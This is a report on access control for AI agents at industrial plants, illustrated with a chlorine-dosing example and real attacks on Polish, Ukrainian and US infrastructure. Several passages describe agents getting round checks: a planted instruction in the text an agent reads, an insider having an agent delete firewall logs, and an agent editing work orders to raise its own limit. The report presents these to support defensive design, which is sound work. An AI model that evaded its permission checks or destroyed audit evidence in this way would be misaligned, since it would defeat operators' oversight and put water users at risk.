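The agent in the example is also allowed to lower the dose. In steps of 0.2, it could reduce chlorine from 2.0 to 1.0 in four hours without breaking a rule. That reduction might be safe when the water is clear but dangerous after a storm has washed mud into the reservoir. Whoever set the lower limit at 1.0 may have considered only ordinary conditions.

ASD's ACSC gives an office example in which an organisation lets an agent install software updates and grants it broad write access to files for that purpose. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting evidence that an investigator might need. Its permissions allow the deletion, even though the insider is not one of the IT staff with special access.

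*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system for agents and acknowledges that the system can ensure an agent takes only permitted actions, but not that it takes the correct one. Permissions also can't make an agent act when it should, such as when the chlorine level needs raising, because they can only allow or refuse commands the agent issues.

Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Chlorine's effect on germs depends roughly on its concentration multiplied by its contact time with the water. Suppose the agent lowers the dose from 2.0 to 1.0 over four hours and, under a separate permission, doubles the flow through the contact tank, which cuts the contact time from 30 minutes to 15. The product falls from 60 to 15, even though each change is within its own limit.

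A rule about the product would catch this, but someone has to think of writing it. An agent with 40 permitted actions has 780 possible pairs of actions and 9,880 possible groups of three, before counting their order or size. Zhou and Zhang survey systems that keep a history of an agent's actions and refuse prohibited combinations. These systems can only account for steps the monitor observes, so the history could be missing a change an operator makes by hand at the pump.

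Permissions in Sharma and Grossman's system also last until someone removes them, so an agent with permission to change one calendar event could later delete another on the same date. The equivalent at a plant is a work order that nobody closes. Giving each permission an expiry time would help.

### Why the check runs outside the model, on every call

An instruction telling the agent never to set chlorine above 2.5 may not hold, because the model processes it together with everything else it reads, including any planted text. David C therefore recommends safeguards that constrain what the system can do and don't use a language model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that attackers can manipulate AI systems into bypassing guardrails and functional safety measures, and says that ordinary access control still applies.

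An agent can still bypass a check that runs in a separate program if it can alter the data the check uses. In the chlorine example, the check needs the current set point, its recent history, the time and the work order. An agent that can edit work orders can raise its own limit. In Wei and Xiong's design, a trusted service signs each grant, so a forged grant pasted into a maintenance report would fail verification.

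The agent also must not be able to bypass the check. In Wei and Xiong's design, an intermediary keeps the passwords and keys and carries out approved calls itself, so the agent never holds them. A plant with older controllers also needs network rules that stop the agent's computer from reaching those controllers directly.

Many agent tools don't even require a login. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 remote servers, which found that about 41 percent required no authentication. These servers offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The measurement covered remote servers in general, so it doesn't show how common the problem is inside plants.

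The check has to run on every call because the agent's plan and the process can change. For example, suppose the check approves a set point of 2.2 at 9:00 and the command waits in a queue. At 9:05 the operator lowers the set point to 1.5. If the command then runs at 9:06, it will raise the dose by 0.7. A check immediately before execution would block it.

Cancelling a permission doesn't undo changes the agent has already made. If the operator closes the work order after the agent has raised the chlorine set point to 2.2, the agent can't make another change, but the set point stays at 2.2 until someone changes it back. Even then, water that has already left the works keeps the extra chlorine.

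Checking every call can be fast. In Wei and Xiong's model, the time per check depends on the number of limits in the grant, not on how much text the agent has read. They cite a system that verifies permissions in about 0.22 milliseconds per link in the delegation chain, a negligible delay for a set-point change.

Wei and Xiong require the check to refuse a command when it can't reach its record of past changes. That is reasonable for a chlorine adjustment, because the old set point stays in force, but it would be a bad rule for a command to shut off a leaking chlorine line. Staff therefore need a way to stop equipment without going through the check.

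### Tool calls, resources or effects

Designers also have to choose whether a permission covers a tool, the thing the tool changes, or the consequences of the change.

| Permission over | Chlorine example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent may use "set dose" with values from 1.0 to 2.5 | Another tool may change the same set point |
| Resources | The agent may write to the chlorine set point | Someone must correctly map every tool to what it changes |
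| Effects | The agent may change chlorine in one supply zone by up to 0.2 mg/L in an hour | Someone must describe everything that a call can do |

Progent, which Sharma and Grossman compare with their own system, restricts an agent's tool calls. Developers list which tools the agent may use and with what values. These rules are simple to check, but control software often has several ways to change the same number. If the agent also has a general tool for writing to the controller's memory, it could set chlorine to 3.0 that way unless someone has written a matching rule.

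AC4A, Sharma and Grossman's system, attaches permissions to resources. An application's developers arrange its resources in a tree, which for a plant might run from site to treatment line to chlorine set point. They also write a function that lists the permissions each call needs. AC4A intercepts each call and lets it through only if the agent's permissions cover everything the call needs. The "set dose" tool and the memory tool would both need write permission for the same set point, so one rule would apply to both.

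In a demonstration, an agent with permission to read a calendar for June 2026 could not read July or add an event on 29 June. The same permissions applied when the agent used the calendar's web page instead of its programming interface. The demonstrations covered a simple game, a calendar, flight booking and a payment wallet. Sharma and Grossman deliberately triggered the requests that the system should block. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would stand up to an attacker or how it would fit into an industrial plant.

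AC4A also can't yet handle numerical conditions well. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a purchase under 200 dollars, and a limit of 2.5 mg/L would pose the same problem. The system also depends on the developers' mapping being correct. If the mapping labels a memory address as pump speed when the address holds the chlorine dose, AC4A will enforce the wrong rule.

Two papers from 2026 propose controlling a command's effects. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which describe everything a tool call may access, send or change, and Wei and Xiong build a formal model around these contracts. A check allows a call only if the agent has permission for every effect in the call's contract. The check blocks useful work when a contract lists too many effects, and it may miss harm when a contract leaves one out.

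Wei and Xiong tie each signed contract to a particular version of the software. Suppose an update makes "set dose" also reset the high-chlorine alarm. The tool's name and inputs are unchanged, so a rule about tool calls would still allow the call. Under their design, the old contract no longer matches the software, so the check refuses the call until there is a new contract.

Looking at effects also makes it easier to notice when a restriction gets lost between systems. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that allows sending mail without specifying the message or recipient. The mail service would therefore verify the credential and deliver the summary even if the agent addressed it to Bob.

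At the waterworks, the permission "1.8 to 2.2 for the next hour" could similarly become "may write to the dosing controller", because an older controller may be unable to check anything more detailed. The plant then has to enforce the range at a gateway or in the controller's own program. *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation* (Lampe and Gold, 2025) also recommends making values read-only unless something on the network needs to change them, since controllers may make values both readable and writable by default.

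Limiting a command by its effects comes closest to what matters in a plant, but this method is the least developed. Wei and Xiong have specified their model but not measured it in operation. Physical effects are also harder to describe than those of sending an email. The result of opening a valve depends on the pressure, the tank levels and the position of other valves, so a useful contract would have to include a model of the process.

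Wei and Xiong also class physical actions as irreversible and require fresh human approval for them. If applied literally, this rule would require 288 approvals a day for an AI system like Google's data-centre cooling controller, which acted every five minutes. A plant would need to separate changes that staff can reverse in time from those they can't. For now, permissions over resources, with numerical limits added, seem more practical.

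### Limits in the process itself

Many control engineers would rather not depend on permissions at all, because permission checks are software, which can fail. Lampe and Gold, who work at Idaho National Laboratory, argue that engineered controls can limit the damage even after an attacker has defeated the security controls. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and it uses no passwords that could be stolen or instructions that could be misread.

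WaterISAC's *’15CFAM’ is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)* suggests sizing a chemical dosing pump so that an overdose is much less likely. If a plant treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour and its pump can deliver at most 400 grams of chlorine an hour, the dose can't exceed 4 mg/L, whatever the set point.

A safety instrumented system can respond to more complicated conditions. At the waterworks, such a system might stop the dosing pump when chlorine rises above 4.5 mg/L. If it has three sensors and acts only when two agree, a single faulty or falsified reading can't cause or prevent a shutdown. Such limits work regardless of who sent the command, so the engineers are right that these limits are stronger than permissions for the hazards they cover.

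However, an agent may be able to interfere with a safety instrumented system. Lampe and Gold note that safety functions now rely on digital technology, and CISA lists bypassed safety processes among the risks of bringing AI into OT. An agent that can change the 4.5 mg/L threshold can disable the protection. The plant should therefore give agents no write access to the safety system, and preferably no network route to it.

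The main objection to relying on process limits alone is that they cover only physical hazards that somebody foresaw. Lampe and Gold acknowledge that engineered controls are hard to scale because engineers often design them for specific situations. With the dosing pump, for example, the same 400 grams of chlorine gives 10 mg/L if the flow drops to 40 cubic metres an hour at night. The engineer would have to foresee low flow and add another limit.

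Process limits also allow a wide range of operation that is bad but not immediately dangerous. WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity for small water systems* makes this point about lye, which waterworks use to make water less acidic. A pipe can be too narrow to deliver an unsafe amount, but utilities also want the amount to be right. Valves and pumps also can't stop an agent from deleting firewall logs or sending customer records to the wrong person.

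Stopping the dosing pump prevents an overdose but leaves new water without chlorine, so an attacker who can repeatedly push the dose to 4.5 mg/L can use the safety shutdown to disrupt the supply. Limiting the agent to 2.5 mg/L keeps the dose well below the shutdown threshold. Permissions matter even more for underdosing, because a smaller pump can prevent too much chlorine but can't guarantee enough. To guard against underdosing, the works needs a minimum set point that the agent cannot lower and an alarm that sounds when the measured chlorine falls too low.

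## What attacks on working plants show about operator credentials

Investigators have described several attacks on working plants in detail, and in most of them the attacker gained access by logging in. The fullest account is of the attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snow. The attacker targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, a national incident-response team, compared the attacks to arson because their only aim was to destroy.

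### The wind and solar farms

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation that usually has no staff. The distribution company, which runs the local grid, monitors and controls the substation remotely through an RTU. Each of the Polish substations also had a gateway that combined a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for outside users. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* found that every gateway's login was open to the internet and allowed accounts to log in without MFA. Companies in the industry also reportedly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have opened many gateways.

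Many farms had divided their internal networks into segments, which should contain an intruder. But the attacker had administrator rights on the gateway and probably used them to get the credentials of a VPN account that could reach every segment. Even without such an account, the attacker could have gotten the same access by reconfiguring the gateway.

Behind the gateway, default credentials opened one type of device after another.

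| Device | Login the attacker used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi RTUs | Default account | Corrupted firmware (the device's built-in software) left them restarting endlessly |
| Mikronika RTUs | Default account with full rights | The attacker deleted system files and the RTUs failed |
| Protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults (two cases) | Default account | The relays shut down and would not restart |
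| Serial device servers, which connect older equipment to the network | Default account | Factory reset, then a new password and an unreachable network address |
| Operator-screen computers with the installer's default password | Default administrator account | Wiped data |
| Operator-screen computers with a different administrator password | None that worked | No damage |

The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity because generation did not depend on the damaged RTUs. CERT Polska judged that the attacker had enough access to disrupt generation as well, though losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

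The default account on the Hitachi RTUs also had permission to replace the firmware. If the account had been read-only, knowing its password would not have been enough to disable the RTU this way. Some of the RTUs could also check that new firmware carried a valid digital signature, but nobody had turned that check on. Even if it had been on, it might not have stopped the attack, because the installed versions had a flaw that let an attacker bypass it.

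### What a changed password did

CERT Polska found no sign of password guessing on the operator-screen computers that still had the default password, which the attacker already knew. Where somebody had set a different administrator password, the attacker tried and failed to break it, and left the computer undamaged.

This is probably the best evidence about credentials in any of these incidents, because the attacker, campaign and type of machine were the same but the password was different. It is still weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because CERT Polska doesn't give the size of either group, and an installer who changes one password may be more careful in other ways.

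The attack also seems to have been partly automated. It went through each network segment in address order and stopped in that segment after a failure. One changed password may therefore have protected later devices that still had their default passwords. A more patient attacker would have moved on to the next device.

Manufacturers and plant owners disagree somewhat about who was responsible for changing the default password. According to SecurityWeek, Hitachi Energy attributed the break-ins to "insufficient cyber-hygiene within the broader system environment". The company is right about the relays, which would have disabled the default account automatically if the installers had followed its recommendations. In an alert reprinted by Manufacturing Business Technology, CISA places the responsibility on plant operators, who should change default passwords immediately and write this requirement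 into their contracts with installers and suppliers.

### Why MFA at the gateway might have failed

If the attacker had only a reused password, MFA on the gateways would probably have stopped the attack at the first step. But some of the gateways had previously had software flaws, in some cases for long periods, including some that let an outsider run code on the device. An attacker who uses such a flaw bypasses the login and therefore MFA. With administrator rights, the attacker could presumably also turn MFA off for later visits.

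Nobody can now tell how the attacker got in, because the attacker reset every gateway to its factory settings that day and erased the logs. Suppose, for illustration, that a reused password opened 20 of the 30 gateways and a flaw opened the other 10. MFA would then have protected at most 20 farms, and fewer if the attacker could also have used a flaw to open some of those 20 gateways.

Even a new password might not have kept the attacker out of the manufacturing company. Its gateway had also been vulnerable in the past, and somebody had stolen the gateway's configuration and posted it on a criminal forum. Once inside, the attacker set the gateway to send out a privileged user's password every week. A company in this position has to patch the gateway, replace the credentials stored on it and check it for changes an intruder made.

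The case for MFA is stronger at the larger of the two heat and power plants, which supplies nearly half a million customers. Logs survived there and show that the attacker logged in to the gateway through several accounts that had no second factor. The gateway's web portal offered saved links to the plant's jump hosts, some with the password already stored, so an intruder with a single gateway password could also log in to those jump hosts. From the jump host, the attacker moved to other machines the same way staff did, which raised little suspicion.

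However, MFA would have helped more early in the year than in December. The first signs of an intruder date from March 2025, and by July somebody had copied the database of every account in the company's Windows network. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this was the same attacker. An intruder with that many credentials, and possibly a foothold inside, has ways to return other than through the gateway.

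Security software, rather than MFA or permissions, limited the damage in December. The attacker sent data-wiping software to the plant's computers, and the security software halted it on more than 100 machines after detecting changes to decoy files. A second attempt the same day also failed, although the attacker destroyed some data on a server by another method. CERT Polska reports no physical effect at this plant.

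### The second heat and power plant

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did suffer a physical effect. Its steam turbine and process water treatment system stopped at about 7 a.m. on 29 December. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the plant's operator assumed the contractors had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated anyway because it knew of the other attacks. The investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska published the result in August 2026 as *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

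The attacker had come from a wind farm. Both sites used a private mobile network that a distribution company ran to communicate with equipment in the field. Such networks have no direct connection to the internet, but this one let any device contact any other. The attacker went from the wind farm's gateway to its mobile router, across the mobile network to a controller at the heat and power plant, and through that controller into the plant's control network.

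Credential measures along the way varied a great deal:

- The wind farm's gateway accepted logins without MFA.
- The installer had changed the default password on the mobile router, as the router requires at first login. The attacker logged in regardless. CERT Polska could not establish how the attacker got the new password, or whether a flaw in the router made it unnecessary.
- The controller at the plant still had its default administrator password, and its login page was reachable from the mobile network.
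- The plant's firewall rejected the attacker's logins, and rejected them again three days later. Attempts on two remote-desktop computers left no sign of success either.

The attacker did not break the password on the plant's firewall, but this made little difference because the attacker was already behind the firewall. The controller with the default password connected to both the supervisory system and the equipment. The attacker studied the network for a week, then stopped three other controllers and locked the staff out of them by setting a password. CERT Polska does not report whether those three had required a password beforehand.

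Staff began restoring the controllers from backups at about 7:30 a.m., while the attacker was still active in the network. The outage was short and no customer lost heat or power. Resetting the controllers also deleted their logs.

A different password on the first controller might well have blocked this route, though a changed password did not protect the mobile router. Stopping devices on the mobile network from contacting each other would have removed the route for this attacker without relying on any password. CERT Polska recommends that plants treat private mobile networks as no more trustworthy than the internet unless they can verify the security themselves. It surveyed users of these networks and found that configurations allowing devices to contact each other were common in Poland.

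### Ukraine, Colonial Pipeline, Aliquippa and Norway

The other well-known cases have thinner public records. In Ukraine, on 23 December 2015, attackers operated circuit breakers at three regional power distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* describes several people working the breakers remotely, through the systems' own control software or ordinary remote-administration tools. The distributors believe the attackers had stolen legitimate credentials beforehand. A US team interviewed staff for the report but couldn't independently review the technical evidence, and did not say whether the distributors used MFA.

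Its advice does recommend MFA, but warns against pairs of factors that an attacker can easily steal together, such as a password and a certificate stored as a file. In the earlier arithmetic, the second factor added much less protection when the thefts were correlated in this way.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, shut down in May 2021 after criminals encrypted its office systems and demanded a ransom. At a hearing that June, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the chief executive said the attackers had apparently logged in through an old VPN profile that the company had not meant to keep in service. The profile required only a password. He said the password was complicated, and that staff normally also needed a token to connect from outside.

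Colonial had MFA on some logins but not all. The company itself stopped the pipeline when it disconnected its operational systems to keep the intruders from reaching them, and the restart took until the following Wednesday. Operators who can't tell how far an intruder has got may have to shut a plant down as a precaution, so a weak login on the office network can interrupt a physical service even if no attacker sends a command to a controller.

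In November 2023 the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, reported a break-in, one of many in a campaign against controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (CISA, FBI and others, 2023, updated 2024) attributes the campaign to a group tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group compromised at least 75 devices in the United States, including at least 34 in the water and wastewater sector. The controllers were connected directly to the internet and had either the default password or none. The attackers put a political message on the screens and replaced the control program with an empty one, so the devices stopped working as intended.

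The same advisory recommends MFA at a VPN or gateway in front of such controllers, but the quickest remedy was to disconnect the controller from the internet and change the password.

On 7 April 2025, attackers opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, Norway, and left it open for four hours. According to SANS, officials think the attackers used a weak password on a control panel reachable over the web. *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that the head of PST, Norway's domestic security service, later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

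The extra flow at the Norwegian dam was 497 litres per second, and Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack* gives the riverbed's capacity as 20,000. Even with the valve fully open, the extra water took up only about 2.5 percent of that capacity, according to heise online's *Cyberattack*. The weak password was fairly harmless here because the valve could not release enough water to overfill the riverbed. PST's *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) calls the operation unsophisticated and lists it under influence operations, because the group publicised it on social media and got a good deal of attention.

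### Oldsmar, which may not have been an attack

On 5 February 2021, the lye setting at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, rose from 100 parts per million to about 11,100. An operator noticed and put it back within minutes. The county sheriff said an intruder had come in through remote-access software, and for two years officials cited Oldsmar as a warning about hackers attacking water systems.

In 2023 Al Braithwaite, who was city manager at the time of the Oldsmar water plant incident, called it a "non-event". He said an employee had clicked the wrong buttons and then reported the error, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). The FBI then said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* Braithwaite's account went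 further, saying the bureau had found no evidence of outside access and thought the employee was the likely cause. The sheriff's office still had the case open.

WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, suggested early on that somebody might have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the last two zeros. That would give 11,000 or 11,100, and press reports contain both figures. This fits a typing error well but doesn't prove one, because an intruder could have typed the same number.

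The dispute matters less for choosing safeguards than it seems to. A limit blocking any lye setting above, say, 200 would have prevented the change whoever made it, while MFA could have helped only against an intruder.

### The incidents compared

The last column in this table is a judgement about what would plausibly have helped, and no investigator has tested it.

| Incident | Entry credential | MFA | Device credentials | Physical effect | Safeguard that might have changed the outcome |
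|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Gateway account, possibly reused, or a software flaw | Absent at the gateways | Defaults on the damaged devices | Remote control lost, generation continued | Unique device passwords; MFA if the attacker used a password |
| Larger Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Several gateway accounts | Absent on those accounts | Some jump-host passwords stored in the portal | None reported | MFA at the gateway, early in the intrusion |
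| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | Default password on a controller | Absent at the wind farm, not reported at the plant | Changed on the router, default on the first controller | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly | Changed controller password; isolation on the mobile network |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Legitimate credentials, probably stolen | Not reported | Not reported | About 225,000 customers lost power | Phishing-resistant MFA; limits on opening many breakers at once |
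| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Password for an old VPN profile | Absent on that profile, used elsewhere | No reported access to controllers | The company shut the pipeline itself | Deleting the old profile, or MFA on it |
| Aliquippa and related sites, 2023 | Default password or none | Absent on the exposed controllers | The same | Controllers stopped working as intended | Removal from the internet; a gateway with MFA |
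| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Weak password, officials think | Not reported | The same web panel | Valve open for four hours, no danger | A gateway with MFA; an alarm on unplanned opening |
| Oldsmar, 2021 (disputed) | Unknown, possibly no intruder | Not reported | Not reported | Lye setting raised for minutes, no harm | A maximum setting |

The evidence is much better for basic credential measures than for fine-grained access control. Several of these plants lacked MFA or had default passwords, and investigators could trace what the attacker did as a result. None of the accounts describes an attacker encountering a permission check on individual commands, so the argument for such checks in the Ukrainian and Oldsmar rows is based only on how they work.

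### Why these cases can't measure the benefit

An attack that MFA stops at login is usually logged but not publicly reported. Published cases are therefore mostly ones in which defenses failed, and counting only those makes weak credentials look nearly universal.

The incident reports also lack a comparison group. Imagine 1,000 plants, of which 900 lack MFA and 100 have it. If attackers break into 18 of the first group and 2 of the second, 90 percent of the victims lack MFA, but the break-in rate is 2 percent in both groups, so MFA made no difference in this example. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many similar plants had MFA and how many of those suffered break-ins, and none of the reports includes those figures.

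The 30 Polish farms are also closer to a single case than to 30 separate tests. One attacker hit them on the same day, and they used much of the same equipment and possibly the same passwords.

Attackers often destroy the evidence too. In Poland they wiped the gateways, and at the smaller plant they damaged the controller they had used to get in so badly that a laboratory could recover nothing from it. Investigators reconstructed the attackers' route partly because older versions of the mobile router's software happened to keep an event log through a factory reset. Without that log and the mobile operator's records, the turbine shutdown might still be attributed to a contractor's mistake.

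That plant nearly recorded an attack as an error, and Oldsmar may have made the opposite mistake. Some attackers also claim attacks that never happened, as the group behind the Unitronics campaign did in Israel. Any count of incidents will therefore miss some real attacks and include some false ones, in unknown proportions.

### What carries over to AI systems

None of these incidents involved an AI system that controlled equipment. The closest connection to AI is that a language model probably wrote a data-wiping script used against the Polish manufacturing company. The cases therefore provide no evidence about prompt injection or about how well permission limits restrain an AI agent.

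The attacks show how much damage a default account allows. An AI agent could use one too, since a language model may have learned the password from the manual. A plant could give an agent an account with no write access and still leave it able to log in to a remote terminal unit (RTU) under the default account. The agent's own permissions don't limit it much until the plant has changed the default passwords and blocked the network route to the RTU.

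Anyone who reached the web portal at the larger heat and power plant could use the stored passwords without learning them. An intruder who reached a server holding an agent's credentials for pumps and valves could use those credentials in the same way, so the plant should protect that server at least as strictly as the jump host and require MFA for every person who administers it.

Operators also have to plan for losing the connection to a plant. The Polish farms kept generating after the distribution companies lost contact with them. If an AI system had been adjusting those farms from a control centre, it would have lost its readings and its ability to send commands at the same time, and its last settings might have stayed in force for days. Local controllers need safe settings to fall back on, and staff need backups and enough practice to restart the equipment themselves, as the operators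 of the smaller heat and power plant did.

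## Why weak credentials persist in control environments

Changing a default password takes a few minutes, so people who secure office networks often find the state of industrial ones hard to believe. Carhart (2026), in *Let's Talk About Why all This OT Stuff is Connected*, describes experienced colleagues from office network security who are shocked that plant equipment is on a network at all and ask why the owners can't just disconnect it. Attackers recently hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, and Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that much of the affected equipment had default passwords or none. Plant owners have reasons for running equipment this way, though some are much better than others.

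### What operators told CISA

In February 2026 CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication: Why Johnny Can't Authenticate*, an interview study of why many plants still use protocols that don't check who sent a command. Secure versions of these protocols have existed for over two decades, according to a CISA statement quoted by MeriTalk. The study covers messages between machines rather than staff logins.

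A government agency interviewed owners and operators in water and wastewater, transportation, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists these sectors but doesn't give the number of interviewees. The study is therefore good evidence of the reasons operators give, but not of how common each reason is. Operators may also be more willing to mention cost to a government agency than to admit they neglected the work.

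Cost came up as a main barrier. Upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally. According to GovWin IQ's *Contractor Implications of CISA’s OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), some manufacturers also charge a licence fee to enable the secure feature. Operators found the costs of firewalls and monitoring more predictable and easier to justify. Relying on those instead is reasonable if the firewalls keep intruders out, but CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025) says the agency and its partners have consistently seen accidental breaks in the separation between networks.

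Most interviewees also found certificates difficult to manage and needed outside help. Field staff look after the devices and a security team looks after the certificates, so it can be unclear who has to renew them. At a plant with 400 devices and two-year certificates, staff have to renew about four a week. Missing one renewal in 200 would leave one device a year with an expired certificate.

Operators worried that authenticating messages might cause a device to drop or delay a critical safety message. IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, allows certain protection messages at most 3 milliseconds from end to end. If an old relay took 2 milliseconds to sign a message and the receiving relay took 2 more to verify it, the message would be late even without counting transmission time.

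Delay is a real problem, but only for some messages. A chlorine set point can arrive a second late without harm, so the 3-millisecond limit is no reason to leave it unsigned. Some of the other worries came from confusing signing with encryption. Signing shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, while encryption hides the contents. Many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace, but they could have signed the messages and left them readable.

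CISA recommends introducing message signing in phases. At first, devices sign messages but still act on those that fail the signature check, so an expired certificate produces a log entry instead of an outage. A forged command would also run during this phase, and staff would find out about it from the log. The plant gets full protection only once its operators are confident enough to have devices reject messages that fail the check.

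Richard Groome of e2e-assure thinks even this is too optimistic for some sites. He told Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) that hardware limits, vendor constraints or the limits of a safety certification can rule out retrofitting, and that such plants need more monitoring instead. His company sells monitoring, but the certification problem is plausible. If changing a controller's software means recertifying it, signing costs far more than the upgrade itself.

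### A command with no sender

Suppose a controller that uses Modbus, one of the most common industrial protocols, keeps its chlorine set point in register 40, in tenths of a milligram per litre. To raise the set point from 2.0 to 2.2, the control server sends a message that means "write 22 to register 40". On an ordinary plant network, the message is twelve bytes long and contains an operation, a register, a value and a few bytes of bookkeeping, but no username, password or signature.

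When a Modbus controller receives a write request, it checks that the message is well formed and that the register exists, then writes the value. The network packet around the message has a source address, but Modbus doesn't require the controller to check it. Automation Networks, a networking vendor, says a device that can reach a Modbus controller can generally read from and write to it. CISA describes unauthenticated traffic as standard in most OT networks.

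A secure protocol lets the controller verify who sent a command. DNP3 Secure Authentication adds this check to a protocol that many power and water utilities use. The controller answers a command with a challenge, and the sender uses a secret session key to compute a short code over the request. The controller acts only if the code is correct. Trout's *Securing DNP3* points out that this shows who sent the command but doesn't hide it. Hiding it requires encryption, which needs its own keys and certificates.

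Plants often disable these features to simplify integration or keep older equipment working, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide to running OT without trusting a device just because it is on the network.

If a controller can't verify anything, a plant can put a gateway in front of it. Gateways at the control centre and the pumping station set up an encrypted connection that carries the old Modbus messages. An outsider who taps the link can't read or change them. But the pumping station's gateway decrypts each message before passing it on, so the last stretch of cable carries plain Modbus, and someone who plugs a laptop in there can still write to register 40.

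| Protection | Forged command from a laptop beside the controller | Message altered between sites | Eavesdropping between sites | Harmful command from the real control server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Modbus | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Plain Modbus between two encrypting gateways | Works | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Signing, enforced by the controller | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
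| Signing and encryption, enforced by the controller | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |

The last column is the same in every row because a signature only shows that the sender has the right key. If the key is on the control server, anyone who can operate that server can send a properly signed command to set chlorine to 5.0.

A gateway also adds a point of failure. Trend Micro's *Lost in Translation*, a study of gateways that translate between industrial protocols, notes that when one fails, operators can no longer monitor the equipment and may be unable to send it commands. A gateway that encrypts Modbus sits in the same place on the line, so a plant that can't tolerate losing the link needs a spare gateway.

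### Why staff logins are weak

The reasons for weak staff logins are more mundane, and several come from how a control room works.

Operators need to see alarms at all times, including during shift changes, but some older software closes the display when users switch. Staying logged in to a shared account keeps the display open, and some devices have only one administrator account. CISA accepts that operators may share privileged accounts on existing systems, and suggests compensating with physical controls and procedures for departing employees. Without those procedures, if 20 people share a password that never changes and two of them are replaced each year, 20 former employees will know it after ten years.

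A fingerprint reader doesn't work through a glove, and taking gloves off may be unsafe, or annoying enough that people look for a way around it. Sites that handle flammable gas commonly ban ordinary phones because they could ignite the gas, which rules out push prompts and code apps. The ban is a good argument against using phones for MFA but a weak one against MFA in general, because a gloved hand can hold a card or press a large button.

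A remote pumping station may have no link to the server that checks logins. A push prompt won't work there, and a time-based code will fail if the station's clock has drifted by several minutes. A hardware key can work, since the station can store the public key itself, but when an employee leaves, somebody has to visit every isolated site to remove that person's public key.

US freight railways have managed a form of MFA at remote trackside equipment. According to CISA, altering safety-critical signalling logic commonly requires a password, a changing code and a button press on the controller itself, so an engineer has to drive out to it. The railways accept this for a small number of dangerous changes and don't require it for every sensor.

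CISA says plants commonly count physical entry as the second authentication factor. This is reasonable for someone standing at the operator screen, but an attacker who comes in over the network bypasses that check. A screen that can also be reached remotely therefore needs another factor for remote users.

A plant may depend on dozens of suppliers that fix their own equipment remotely, sometimes at night. Giving each technician an account means keeping up with other companies' staff changes, so it is easier to give each supplier one login and leave it enabled. According to CISA, many operators already open supplier access only for set maintenance windows. CISA also warns that operators must grant access in time, because people who can't get in when they need to tend to set up unofficial connections.

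An installer who uses the same password at every site can send any technician to any of them, but the attacker in Poland exploited this kind of reuse. Changing the passwords afterwards is simple, but changing all of them is hard. CISA notes that even customers who change insecure defaults will probably make a mistake eventually, especially in systems with dozens of vendors. A team that correctly changes 99 percent of 400 default passwords still misses four. Manufacturers could remove the problem in new devices by shipping them without default passwords, as CISA asks buyers to demand, but this would not fix devices already installed.

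Weak credentials persist partly because control equipment lasts for decades. If a plant replaces 5 percent of its controllers each year, the last of today's controllers will go in twenty years. Until then, the new controllers have to communicate with the old ones, often with their security features turned off. CISA suggests buying new devices that use the secure protocol by default and translate only for older equipment, so the plant can improve gradually. Buying a single vendor's closed system is riskier. GovWin IQ reports that one owner in the interview study had to remove an entire architecture after the vendor went out of business.

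Gloves, phone bans and missing network connections limit which kinds of MFA a plant can use. Old equipment is a stronger reason for weak credentials, but it mostly justifies leaving the controllers unchanged. It doesn't explain why a remote-access gateway lacks MFA, since gateways are much easier to replace than controllers.

### How many plants use MFA for remote access

Surveys suggest that MFA on remote connections has become much more common. SANS Institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* (2024) reported a drastic increase since 2019, and after its 2025 survey the security training organisation described MFA as becoming commonplace. That word is too vague to show how widely MFA is used. A respondent could also truthfully report using MFA even if it protects the main gateway but not a supplier's separate modem.

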